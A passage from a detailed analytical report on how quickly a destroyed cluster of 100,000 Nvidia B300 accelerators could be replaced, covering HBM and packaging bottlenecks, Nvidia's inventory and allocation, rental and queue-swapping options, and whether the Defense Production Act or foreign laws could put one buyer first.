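With shorter stacks, 100,000 packages need 6.4 million memory chips instead of 9.6 million. If computing speed limits the owner's work, 100,000 packages are still enough, and the owner saves a third of the memory chips. If memory capacity limits it, the owner needs 150,000 packages, which use the same 9.6 million memory chips and 50% more logic dies, base dies and packaging.

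Nvidia appears to be planning a similar change for a later product. Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, roughly five to eight months after the October report, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). SK hynix says shorter stacks let customers build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. It has also planned for a move from 12-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E, whose chips hold 4 GB each instead of 3 GB. Such a stack would hold 32 GB, only 4 GB less than today's 12-layer stack.

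HBM3, the predecessor of HBM3E, is a weaker option. It has the same number of data connections, so a B300 might be able to run it at a lower speed. At 6.4 gigabits per second per connection, the accelerator would lose about 20% of its memory speed. Nvidia would have to qualify HBM3 for use with the B300. There may also be little HBM3 to buy, because memory makers have moved most production to newer types.

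Nvidia could also accept slower stacks of the same type. It lowered Rubin's published memory speed from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Each connection now has to run at about 9.4 gigabits per second instead of 10.7. The makers had shown HBM4 running at 11 or more, but not every production stack is that fast, so the lower requirement lets Nvidia use some that would otherwise be too slow.

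If the lower speed raised the usable share of stacks from 80% to 84%, supply would grow by 5%, which is more than the share of a quarter's output that the standard example needs. The gain would probably be smaller for the B300, because HBM3E is a mature product and fewer stacks fail.

Memory supply may not have been Nvidia's only reason. Nvidia gave no explanation, and it also lowered the speed of Rubin's links to other accelerators, although those links don't depend on HBM. A problem with power or signal quality could account for both changes.

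### Memory that chip designers already hold

Nvidia buys HBM before it needs it, so it always has some stacks in storage. Its accounts listed $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up 30–70% of the raw materials meant for GPUs. Applying the GPU share of inventory used earlier gives a midpoint estimate of about $1.4 billion of unpackaged HBM. At $4,320 of HBM per accelerator, that is enough for 330,000 B300s, with a range of about 185,000 to 490,000.

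This stock is the fastest source of memory for a replacement order. Even the low estimate is almost twice what the standard example needs. But the stock is small relative to Nvidia's needs. At the late-2025 rate of about 91,000 accelerators a week, memory for 330,000 would have lasted less than four weeks. Nvidia probably keeps the stock so that a late delivery doesn't stop TSMC's packaging lines. Using a third of it for one owner would delay nobody at first, but Nvidia would have less protection against late deliveries until it rebuilt the stock.

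The estimate depends on assumptions about what the raw materials are, and Nvidia may hold more HBM now than it did in January. Its total inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July, though higher memory prices could explain part of the increase.

Other designers hold much less. AMD listed $752 million of raw materials in March 2026. If 40% of that was for AI accelerators and half of that share was HBM, the HBM would have been enough for about 35,000 B300s. AMD would have little reason to sell it to a competitor.

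### Is memory or packaging the tighter limit?

HBM probably limits total output more than anything else in late 2026, with packaging close behind. Memory was already tighter than packaging at the end of 2025, when the four large designers used 97% of the HBM supply but only 84% of CoWoS packaging capacity.

The best recent evidence that memory may be scarcer than packaging in 2027 is Nvidia's planned move to shorter stacks. With eight-layer stacks, Nvidia can make more accelerators from the same amount of memory, but it needs more packaging to do so. That trade makes sense if Nvidia expects memory to be the tighter limit. If packaging were tighter, Nvidia would want as much memory as possible in every package.

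Reported shortages also suggest that HBM is scarcer than CoWoS packaging. TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink to about 10% by the end of 2026, while SK hynix's customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. The HBM shortage would disappear only if at least half of those requests were duplicates.

Nvidia's output is weaker evidence. The packaging capacity it is expected to receive in 2026 would be enough for 180,000 or more B300s a week, but it seems to ship about 150,000 accelerators a week. A memory shortage could explain part of the difference, but so could errors in either estimate.

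Some evidence points to bottlenecks other than memory. TSMC's July statement and possible price increase suggest that packaging is scarce too. Nvidia's stock of unpackaged HBM suggests that memory was not delaying its packaging day to day, at least in January. For Rubin, 3 nm logic wafers are also scarce, and in March Chiam and colleagues considered logic the main bottleneck.

The ranking matters little for one owner, because Nvidia can supply 800,000 stacks from its inventory and planned deliveries, but it matters much more for the world's stock of accelerators. Making an extra 2,000 B300s a week would take 16,000 extra stacks a week. That is only about 1% of the world's HBM output, but the makers have already promised next year's output to customers. If they had to start new wafers to make the extra stacks, the estimate for replacing all 100,000 accelerators would rise from 80 weeks to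 86.

Packaging could again become a tighter limit than memory during 2027. SK hynix expects its M15X fab, which makes HBM4, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and Micron's Singapore plant should add supply after that. Shorter stacks would also let designers build more packages from the same amount of memory, and TSMC or its partners would have to assemble the extra packages.

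## Who receives the next chips

Nvidia finishes 100,000 accelerators in about a week or less, but other customers have ordered nearly all of them. Unless a government steps in, the owner's wait depends on the orders it has already placed and on whom Nvidia chooses to serve first.

### How Nvidia divides its output

A large customer usually begins by giving Nvidia a forecast of how many accelerators it will need over the next year or two. Nvidia uses these forecasts to book wafers, packaging and memory. A forecast doesn't oblige the customer to buy anything, so a customer who fears a shortage has a reason to exaggerate its needs.

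In a shortage, sellers often make purchase orders non-cancellable, so the customer has to pay even if its data center isn't ready in time. A long-term agreement fixes volumes for several quarters or years. Some customers also pay part of the price in advance, which gives the seller cash to pay its own suppliers and makes the order more credible.

Nvidia relies on prepayment much less than the memory makers do. According to Nvidia (2026), customer advances accounted for $13.0 billion, or 7%, of its revenue in the six months to July 26. Most customers pay after delivery, and at the end of July they owed Nvidia $63.1 billion. Contracts longer than a year made up only $3.2 billion of the revenue still to come, probably mostly for support. Customers' firm orders for Nvidia hardware therefore seem to run for a year or less, although Nvidia has promised to buy from its own suppliers for several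 years.

Nvidia doesn't auction its chips, and its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in February 2027. But a higher list price wouldn't move one customer ahead of another.

Nvidia decides the order in which customers receive its chips and publishes no rule for it. On an earnings call in February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company tried to allocate fairly and saw no reason to send chips to data centers that weren't ready. By that standard, an owner that lost its chips has a good case for quick delivery only if it still has an empty, powered hall to put the new ones in.

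If Nvidia moved 100,000 replacement accelerators to the front of the queue and spread the delay among its other customers, each later delivery would slip by less than five days, at a rate of 150,000 accelerators a week. A fire at one customer's site doesn't excuse Nvidia from its contracts with the others, but sellers' standard terms often treat delivery dates as estimates, which leaves room for such a short delay.

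Nvidia would earn nothing extra by helping an owner replace destroyed chips, because it can sell the same chips to someone else at the same price, so its reasons for helping would be strategic. A large customer left without chips might switch to Google's TPUs. Nvidia also has a financial stake in the survival of some customers. It held $99 billion of equity investments in July, some of them in AI developers, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a site that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have less reason to help a small owner without such ties.

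### What Nvidia's supply commitments secure

Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make from its suppliers, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. In November, Shilov and Schilling (*NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*) both put them at $390 billion, up 40% from the previous quarter.

Nvidia broke down the July total by fiscal year:

| Period | Supply commitments |
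|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

The $92 billion is more than Nvidia needs for the products it expects to sell by January. Those should cost it about $62 billion, if costs stay at 25% of revenue. The rest probably pays for stock and capacity for 2027.

Nvidia says the commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts memory alone at $160 billion. But total commitments grew by exactly that amount in the July quarter, so the headline may refer to that increase instead.

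A commitment reserves some of a supplier's future output for Nvidia, so other chip designers can't buy it. It can also lead the supplier to build a new plant. At the October quarter's costs, the $390 billion in commitments would pay for more than three years of production. The parts in 100,000 B300 packages cost about $780 million, or 0.2% of that amount, so Nvidia wouldn't need new supply contracts to replace them.

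However, a commitment doesn't make parts arrive sooner, and suppliers can still fall behind schedule. Two-thirds of the July total was for the period after January 2027, and much of it will go into Rubin and later chips. Some of the increase may reflect higher memory prices rather than more memory. The agreements are between Nvidia and its suppliers, so they don't entitle any customer to an accelerator.

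Under some of these agreements, Nvidia may be able to cancel or reschedule deliveries before it places firm orders, sometimes at extra cost. It could then order more B300 parts and fewer Rubin parts, for example, but the new parts would still take months to become accelerators.

### Where the owner could get chips

An owner has four main sources of replacement accelerators. The table ranks them by how soon each could supply all 100,000, using the replacement formula and the rough estimates explained below.

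| Source | Rough size | First accelerators running | All 100,000 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's scheduled deliveries | 15,000 a week for a very large customer | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Nvidia's finished stock | 190,000–660,000 | 6 weeks | 13–19 weeks |
| Another buyer's place in the queue | 450,000 in racks on their way to customers | 8–12 weeks | 15–25 weeks |
| Rented capacity | 13,000 a month | Days | About 8 months |

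Rented accelerators are the fastest source for a small number because they are already running, but they are the slowest source for the full 100,000. An owner would probably use several sources at once.

### The owner's scheduled deliveries

The largest cloud companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, accounted for 55% of its data-center revenue in the July quarter. The same share of 150,000 accelerators a week is about 82,000. If five or six companies split these evenly, each receives roughly 15,000 a week, enough to reach 100,000 in seven weeks.

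Such a company can install the new racks where it had already planned to, rather than at the damaged site, and move the interrupted work to them. This source is the fastest because the company needs no permission from Nvidia and the planned sites should already have crews and power.

The company then has its old computing power back but not the growth it had planned. Suppose it had 1,000,000 accelerators and expected 1,100,000 seven weeks later. After losing 100,000, it has 900,000, and seven weeks of deliveries bring it back to 1,000,000. It stays 100,000 below its plan until it gets chips that it had not already ordered. The setback in weeks is

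setback = accelerators lost ÷ scheduled deliveries per week

Losing 100,000 accelerators sets a company back about seven weeks if it receives 15,000 a week, and 33 weeks if it receives 3,000. The setback is shorter if deliveries grow, because the company replaces the lost accelerators in fewer weeks.

A smaller owner may have bought its whole cluster in one order and have no more chips on the way. It would have to join the queue, and waits quoted in November ranged from 14 to 40 weeks. Even if it then received 15,000 chips a week, the last of 100,000 replacements would arrive after 21–47 weeks.

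The smaller owner also has to find the money again. The accelerators alone cost about $4.3 billion, an insurer may take months to pay, and property insurance commonly excludes war damage. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, though it gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year. It believes that many AI developers and smaller cloud companies can't borrow on good enough terms to get the infrastructure they want.

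An AI developer that rents its cluster may have no orders with Nvidia. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI uses accelerators that Oracle supplies. If they were destroyed, Oracle could replace them with chips from later Nvidia deliveries, but other Oracle customers may be expecting those chips. How soon OpenAI received replacements would depend on its contract with Oracle as well as on Nvidia.

### Nvidia's finished stock

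Nvidia's inventory has grown since January, but less of it consists of finished products.

| Inventory at cost | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Unfinished goods | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* that finished goods made up 22% of Nvidia's inventory in July, down from 58% a year earlier. The rest was raw materials and unfinished goods.

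It is hard to tell how many accelerators the $6.9 billion represents. If GPUs make up 75% of it, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, they cost Nvidia about $5.1 billion. At $7,800 each, that would be 660,000 B300s.

The number is lower if Nvidia still has the roughly 700,000 H200s it held at the end of 2025. An H200 probably costs about $4,000 to make, so the January stock would have included about $2.8 billion of them. If Nvidia still had all of them in July, the rest of the GPU stock would equal only 300,000 B300s. Memory has also become more expensive. If its price has doubled, the two estimates fall to 425,000 and 190,000.

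Nvidia probably sold few of the H200s to China. The US government licensed small shipments, but the Chinese government restricted them, and the sales made up less than 1% of data-center revenue in the July quarter, or under $900 million. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge for unwanted H200 stock and purchase obligations, equal to the cost of about 100,000 chips. The charge would probably have been larger if Nvidia had expected most of the 700,000 to remain unsold, so it may have sold many of them outside China or expected to.

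Nvidia's stock of finished goods in July was less than four weeks of sales, so most of it was probably waiting to go to customers who had already ordered it. Taking 100,000 B300s from this stock would still divert chips from other customers. It would use between 15% and 53% of the finished accelerators, and Nvidia would have to replace them from later output.

The 13–19 week estimate for this source is the earlier one for finished packages. It assumes that accelerators are installed at 15,000 a week or at xAI's slower pace.

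### Another buyer's place in the queue

Server makers hold more accelerators than the owner needs. Rack assembly, testing and shipping take about three weeks, so at 150,000 accelerators a week, they have about 450,000 at any time. Other buyers are waiting for these racks, and the owner could offer to take over some of their orders.

The customers most willing to sell their chips would be those who can't use them on time. Nvidia warns that some customers may postpone purchases because they lack money or a finished data center. If only 5% of a quarter's deliveries were going to unfinished sites, that would be almost 100,000 accelerators.

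A buyer who is ready to use its chips would want compensation for waiting. Suppose a B300 rents for $4 an hour. Over 13 weeks, it brings in

$4 × 24 hours × 91 days = $8,736

A buyer that gave up its place in line for three months would therefore lose up to about $8,700 per accelerator, or 20% of the purchase price. Compensating buyers for 100,000 accelerators would cost around $870 million. A large AI company could plausibly pay that to get its cluster back three months sooner.

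A large owner could also take another company's deliveries this quarter in exchange for the same number of its own next quarter, plus a smaller payment for the delay. An owner with no later deliveries to trade can only pay cash.

Money may not be enough to obtain chips that other companies have on order, because the companies with the most on order include the owner's competitors. A rival AI developer might gain more from keeping the owner behind than from the payment. Nvidia, the server maker, and any lender that financed the racks would probably have to approve the transfer. The table includes four to eight weeks for these negotiations.

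### Rented capacity

In November 2025, Huang said ["cloud GPUs are sold out"]. Nvidia published his remark with its quarterly results, so he was speaking partly to investors. But a cloud company has little reason to leave accelerators idle in a shortage, and most of its machines are under contract.

The owner therefore depends largely on cloud rental contracts that end. The world may now have about 35 million H100-equivalents. As a rough calculation, suppose cloud companies rent out a third of them on contracts that last three years on average. Contracts for about 320,000 H100-equivalents then end each month. If the existing customers renew nine-tenths of these, about 32,000 H100-equivalents become free each month, equal to 13,000 B300s. An owner who got all of them would need almost eight months to collect 100,000 B300s.

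An owner could get more accelerators by paying existing customers to leave or by renting from Nvidia's partners. Nvidia has promised to spend $8 billion on cloud services for its own research in the year to January 2028. That would rent about 230,000 accelerators for the year at $4 an hour each. Nvidia could lend some of them to the owner, but it would then have fewer for its own research.

Nvidia has also promised to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, which can rent it to other customers instead if they pay more. These agreements total $36 billion. Of that, $6 billion falls in the year to January 2028, enough to rent about 170,000 accelerators at the same price. An owner could approach the cloud companies directly, but other customers may claim the capacity first, and almost none of the spending starts before February 2027.

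Short-term contracts are expensive. In November 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported that Anthropic had a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on such contracts. Renting 100,000 B300s at $4 an hour would cost about $870 million a quarter, more than that loss. An owner could afford the rent for a few months if it protected a valuable training run, but five quarters of rent would cost as much as buying the accelerators.

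### Moving the work to other chips and sites

Accelerators elsewhere can replace the lost cluster only if they can run the same work. Most programs for Nvidia chips use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, along with routines that engineers have tuned for a particular GPU. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software. Engineers can move the numbers in a checkpoint to another type of chip, but they may need to change the training program extensively.

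A team new to TPUs or Trainium would probably need several months to get a large training run working well. That is longer than a large customer would wait for new Nvidia chips. A company such as Anthropic, which already uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, could move some work within days or weeks.

Moving the models that serve customers to another type of chip may be easier than moving the interrupted training run. For instance, an owner could serve customers from TPUs and use the freed Nvidia GPUs for training. But Google and Amazon have their own customers waiting for chips, so even an owner whose software can run on any chip would still have to find available ones.

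Replacement chips may also be spread over several sites. Inside one data center, accelerators exchange data constantly over a very fast network. Between sites, engineers usually give each site a full copy of the model and let it train on different data. The sites then have to combine their results. For two sites, the time needed is roughly

exchange time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed

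Sites that jointly train a model with ten trillion parameters, at two bytes each, have to send 160 terabits after each training step. This takes 16 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. If each step takes 30 seconds to compute, the sites can exchange the results of one step while they compute the next, and the run loses little speed. Over a link of 1 terabit per second, the exchange takes 160 seconds, and the run becomes more than five times slower.

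Engineers can reduce this problem by letting each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. With 100 steps between exchanges, the slower link adds 1.6 seconds per step. The model may learn a little less from each step, and the team would have to test the method before using it for an expensive run.

Companies that have prepared for it can train a model across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. An owner without fast links between its sites could still use scattered accelerators to run smaller experiments or serve customers, which would free its largest remaining cluster for the main training run.

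### Did acting first save Nokia?

Nokia and Ericsson, two phone makers that depended on the same Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, fared differently after a small fire there in March 2000 (Latour, *Trial by Fire*, Wall Street Journal, 2001). Workers put out the fire within minutes, but smoke and water contaminated the clean rooms. Philips first told both companies to expect a delay of about a week.

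Nokia began checking on the affected parts every day. When it learned the delay would be much longer, it pressed Philips to make chips for it at other plants, including ones in the Netherlands and China, and asked other suppliers for more. Ericsson reacted later and had no other source for some key parts. It lost about $400 million in potential sales. Its share of the phone market fell from 12% to 9% within a year, while Nokia's rose from 27% to 30%.

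Nokia had advantages over Ericsson besides speed, so the story doesn't prove that the first company to act wins, though people often tell it that way. Nokia was the larger customer, which gave it more influence over Philips. It also had alternative suppliers for some parts, while Ericsson had cut back on backup suppliers in the 1990s to save money. An earlier call could have helped Ericsson claim some of Philips's spare capacity, but Ericsson would still have lacked a second supplier for some parts. Ericsson's phone business also had other problems, so the fire explains only part of its decline.

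The comparison with a destroyed AI cluster is also limited, because the Philips fire reduced the supply of chips and left several customers competing for the rest. If a customer's cluster burns down, Nvidia's production continues, and its other customers need no more chips than before. However, Nokia could get extra chips from plants with spare capacity, while Nvidia's suppliers have little.

Calling Nvidia quickly would matter more if several owners lost clusters in the same week. By the low estimate, Nvidia's finished stock couldn't fully replace two clusters of 100,000 B300s, so the second owner to call might have to negotiate with other buyers. If only one owner lost a cluster, waiting two weeks to call would probably add about two weeks to the replacement time. Having no deliveries on order could add three to nine months.

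## Whether a government could put one buyer first

An owner with no chips on order could wait 21 to 47 weeks for the last of 100,000 replacements. Its government may want the cluster back sooner, for instance because the armed forces use the owner's models, and could order Nvidia to serve this owner first. That would help only if four premises hold:

1. The government has the legal power to put one buyer's order first.
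2. The power reaches the company that holds the scarce chips or parts.
3. That company has the chips or can make them.
4. The chips arrive much sooner than they would through ordinary bargaining.

In the United States, all four conditions can hold for accelerators that Nvidia has already finished or nearly finished. The argument is much weaker for additional accelerators, because American law doesn't bind most of the plants that would have to make them.

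### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can decide that a contract is necessary for national defense, and work on it then "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes this clause and calls it queue-jumping. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities among users, a broader power that presidents have rarely used since the 1950s.

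The Defense Department routinely requires suppliers to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes a priority clause as standard in nearly all eligible Defense Department contracts, and the department has used it for the B-2 bomber and Air Force One.

An AI cluster is a less obvious case, but the act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the restoration of critical infrastructure. Under a 2012 executive order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first determine that a program promotes national defense. A secretary could probably make that determination for a cluster that runs military or intelligence work, but it would be harder to make for one that trains a consumer chatbot.

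The president may also have to find that accelerators are a "scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition for using Title I at all. The statute requires it only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and one order for less than a week of Nvidia's output would hardly do that.

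The buyer put first can be a private company. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a nearly bankrupt private utility in California. This is the nearest precedent for putting a private AI company first, although the orders lasted less than three weeks and protected an existing supply.

### DO and DX ratings

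The Commerce Department runs the rating system for industrial goods and lets several other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, rate orders. A company can't rate its own order. An AI developer would need an agency to buy the accelerators for it or to authorize it to place a priority-rated order. There are two ratings:

| | DO | DX |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | An authorized agency | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense |
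| Orders it goes ahead of | Unrated orders | Unrated and DO orders |
| Supplier's deadline to accept or refuse | 15 working days | 10 working days |

For emergency preparedness, an agency can shorten the deadline to hours.

A rating passes down the supply chain. If an agency places a DO order with Dell for racks, Dell has to put the same rating on its order to Nvidia for accelerators, and Nvidia has to put it on its orders for parts. Each supplier changes its schedule only as far as it must to meet the delivery date.

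A supplier can't refuse a rated order because another customer ordered first or offered more money, and it can't charge the rated customer a higher price. It may refuse if it doesn't sell the item, or if the buyer won't accept its normal terms of sale and payment. So even with a rating, the owner would still need $4.3 billion to buy 100,000 B300s.

The supplier must refuse a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest date it can. A rating therefore can't make Nvidia deliver chips that don't exist yet. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for Nvidia, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

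A DO rating may not put the owner first, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and some of their hardware orders may already carry DO ratings. The owner would need a DX rating to go ahead of those orders. The Defense Department keeps DX for its most urgent programs, such as nuclear missile submarines, so a commercial AI cluster would be an unusual addition.

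### Is the act in force in December 2026?

The U.S. government can almost certainly still use the Defense Production Act to put one buyer first, but only until December 11 unless Congress renews it. Most of the act would have expired on September 30. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving that date to December 11 in a stopgap spending bill. The text the House took up on September 1, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has matching extensions for other programs. President Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

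The government was still using the act after September. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, which covers subsidies, loans and purchases.

Congress has let the act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The earlier lapse overlapped with the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other laws to keep military orders first. Those laws cover the needs of the armed forces, so they would do little for a private AI company.

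The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some parts of the act never expire. One of these protects companies from liability if they break other contracts to obey an order under the act.

A longer renewal might come with tighter conditions. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 but allow Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026), proposed in June, would extend the act to the same date without new conditions.

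After a foreign attack, a president could still help an owner under H.R. 7688 by declaring a national emergency. An accidental fire at one company would be much harder to fit into any of the three categories.

### Threats against AI and chip companies

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic tailor its Claude model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Lawfare judged that he was probably threatening to use Title I and that this would be an enormous escalation. It added that the possible demands under Title I vary widely and that each needs its own legal analysis. A demand to deliver standard accelerators early is much closer to ordinary use of the act than a demand to change a product.

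In November, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to press Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. One unnamed official said the act could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions never happened (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Post relied on three unnamed people, so it is unclear who is right.

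Neither case involved moving a buyer up the queue for chips. Trump invoked the act in June for munitions and related supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. An order to replace an AI cluster would therefore be new, although each legal step in it has a precedent.

### Where American power stops

Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and the large American cloud companies are all within reach of a rating. The makers of the scarcest parts mostly aren't:

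| What the owner needs | Who holds or makes it | Does a US rating bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Nvidia | Yes |
| Racks on their way to customers | Dell, Supermicro and Asian server makers | Only the American companies |
| Use of installed accelerators | US cloud companies | Probably |
| New logic wafers | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Only at its Arizona plant |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC in Taiwan | No |
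| New HBM | SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea | No |
| New HBM | Micron, in Taiwan and Japan | Unclear |

Micron is an American company, so a rating could bind its headquarters. But its HBM plants belong to subsidiaries that must obey the laws of Taiwan and Japan, and a conflict between those laws and an American order could take a long time to settle.

These limits matter less for a single owner than the table suggests, because Nvidia has already bought the wafers, packaging and memory for its next deliveries. If the US government orders Nvidia to send 100,000 of those accelerators to one customer, TSMC and SK hynix don't have to change anything. A US rating can therefore redirect chips made in Taiwan even though it doesn't bind TSMC.

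The limits matter much more for rebuilding the world's stock of accelerators, because no American agency can order Asian plants to make the extra wafers and memory stacks required.

The US government can use export controls to forbid TSMC to ship certain chips to certain buyers, because TSMC uses American equipment and software. It did so with Huawei in 2020. But it can't use these controls to make TSMC produce more chips or serve a particular customer first.

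### What plants in the United States can make

TSMC's first Arizona fab uses the same family of processes that the B300 is made with, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. Industry estimates put the fab's output at very roughly 20,000 wafers a month. A priority rating could put the wafers for the standard example ahead of other orders; it needs about 6,300, or around ten days of the fab's output.

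The finished wafers would still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Amkor is building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, but under its 2025 plans production starts only in 2028. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but the B300 would have to be redesigned for Intel's packaging technology. *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* (Li, 2026) reports that Google and Nvidia were exploring Intel as a backup for making and packaging their next chips. That might help replace a cluster destroyed a few years from now.

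US memory production is further behind. Micron makes ordinary DRAM in Virginia, and its new fab in Idaho was due to produce its first wafers in 2027. SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028. For now, even a B300 with logic dies from Arizona needs memory and packaging from Asia.

Rubin depends on Asia even more. TSMC's Arizona site won't make 3 nm wafers in volume until 2027, so a rating there wouldn't yet help an owner who wanted Rubins.

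Under Title III, the government can pay companies to build more capacity, but the sums are small for this industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund behind Title III can carry over at most $750 million of uncommitted money from year to year, and purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortfall need an act of Congress. H.R. 7688 would raise the carryover cap to $2 billion. The Defense Department has asked for about $30 billion for 2027, but mainly for areas such as minerals, chemicals and munitions. Even with enough money, a new packaging plant takes years to reach full output.

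### Asking other governments

The Defense Department has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Japan and South Korea, which both signed in 2023. Each side promises to help the other get priority for defense orders. The department could ask the South Korean government to have SK hynix or Samsung deliver memory for a U.S. military order first. South Korea can ask the United States for priority ratings on South Korean defense orders.

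These arrangements aren't binding. In many partner countries, companies only sign a voluntary code of conduct. The arrangements also cover only defense orders, so a commercial training cluster would qualify only if the Pentagon adopted it as a defense project. Taiwan, the most important country for logic wafers and packaging, has no such arrangement with the United States.

Washington would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy with Taiwan. It has plenty of leverage, since it sells Taiwan most of its weapons and sets the tariffs on Taiwanese exports to the United States. TSMC also has a good commercial reason to help, because Nvidia is one of its largest customers. The request would be small, less than two days of TSMC's output. But a request to take that capacity from Apple or AMD would put TSMC in conflict with another American customer, and TSMC would want to know who was liable for the delay.

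### Priority powers in Europe and Asia

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 includes a power similar to an American rating. If the supply of semiconductors is so badly disrupted that critical sectors can't work properly, the member states can activate a crisis stage. The European Commission can then require certain chipmakers to accept priority-rated orders, which go ahead of their other contracts. The power covers plants with a special status under the act and some others that have received public money. The price must be fair, and a company can object that it lacks the capacity or that the order would be an unreasonable burden.

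This power would hardly help the owner of a burned-down cluster. A fire at a data center doesn't disrupt the supply of chips, so the crisis stage probably wouldn't begin. The power also doesn't reach TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and no plant in Europe makes the B300's logic dies, CoWoS packages or HBM. The Commission has been working on a revision, known as Chips Act 2.0, but new priority rules wouldn't change where those parts are made.

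Governments in Asia have more of the right factories on their territory, though their powers are for other purposes:

| Place | Relevant power | Likely use for a foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A mobilization law lets the government requisition goods in war or a similar emergency | Low in peacetime, so the government would have to persuade TSMC |
| South Korea | Emergency supply measures, used for face masks in 2020 and urea in 2021 | Low, since the law protects domestic supply |
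| Japan | Chipmakers that take certain subsidies promise to keep producing and to respond to shortages | Some influence over Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima |

In a shortage, each of these governments would probably put its own buyers first. South Korea, for example, has AI companies that also want Nvidia accelerators, and it could trade SK hynix's memory to get them.

The Dutch government showed in 2025 how such an intervention can go wrong. It used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch suspended the order after about seven weeks. They had legal power over the headquarters, but an essential step took place at a plant in another country.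 An American order to control production in Asia would face the same problem.

### Did TSMC put carmakers first in 2021?

Governments tried persuasion during the pandemic's car chip shortage. Carmakers had canceled chip orders early in the pandemic, and when car sales recovered, the foundries had already given that capacity to makers of phones and computers. By January 2021, the United States, Germany, Japan and the European Union had all asked Taiwan for help. German economy minister Peter Altmaier wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, and asked her to raise the matter with TSMC.

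Wang had no peacetime power to give orders, so she met with TSMC and other foundries and asked them to cooperate. TSMC first offered to favor car chips if it could get more output from its lines. Within days it said it was reallocating wafer capacity to carmakers and moving their wafers through its fabs faster, as hot lots.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Governments ask, and TSMC agrees to reallocate capacity |
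| May 2021 | TSMC's chairman expects to meet customers' minimum needs by the end of June |
| All of 2021 | TSMC plans to make about 60% more of a key type of car chip than in 2020 |
| All of 2021 | Carmakers build around 10 million fewer cars than planned because of missing chips |
| 2022–2023 | The shortage gradually ends |

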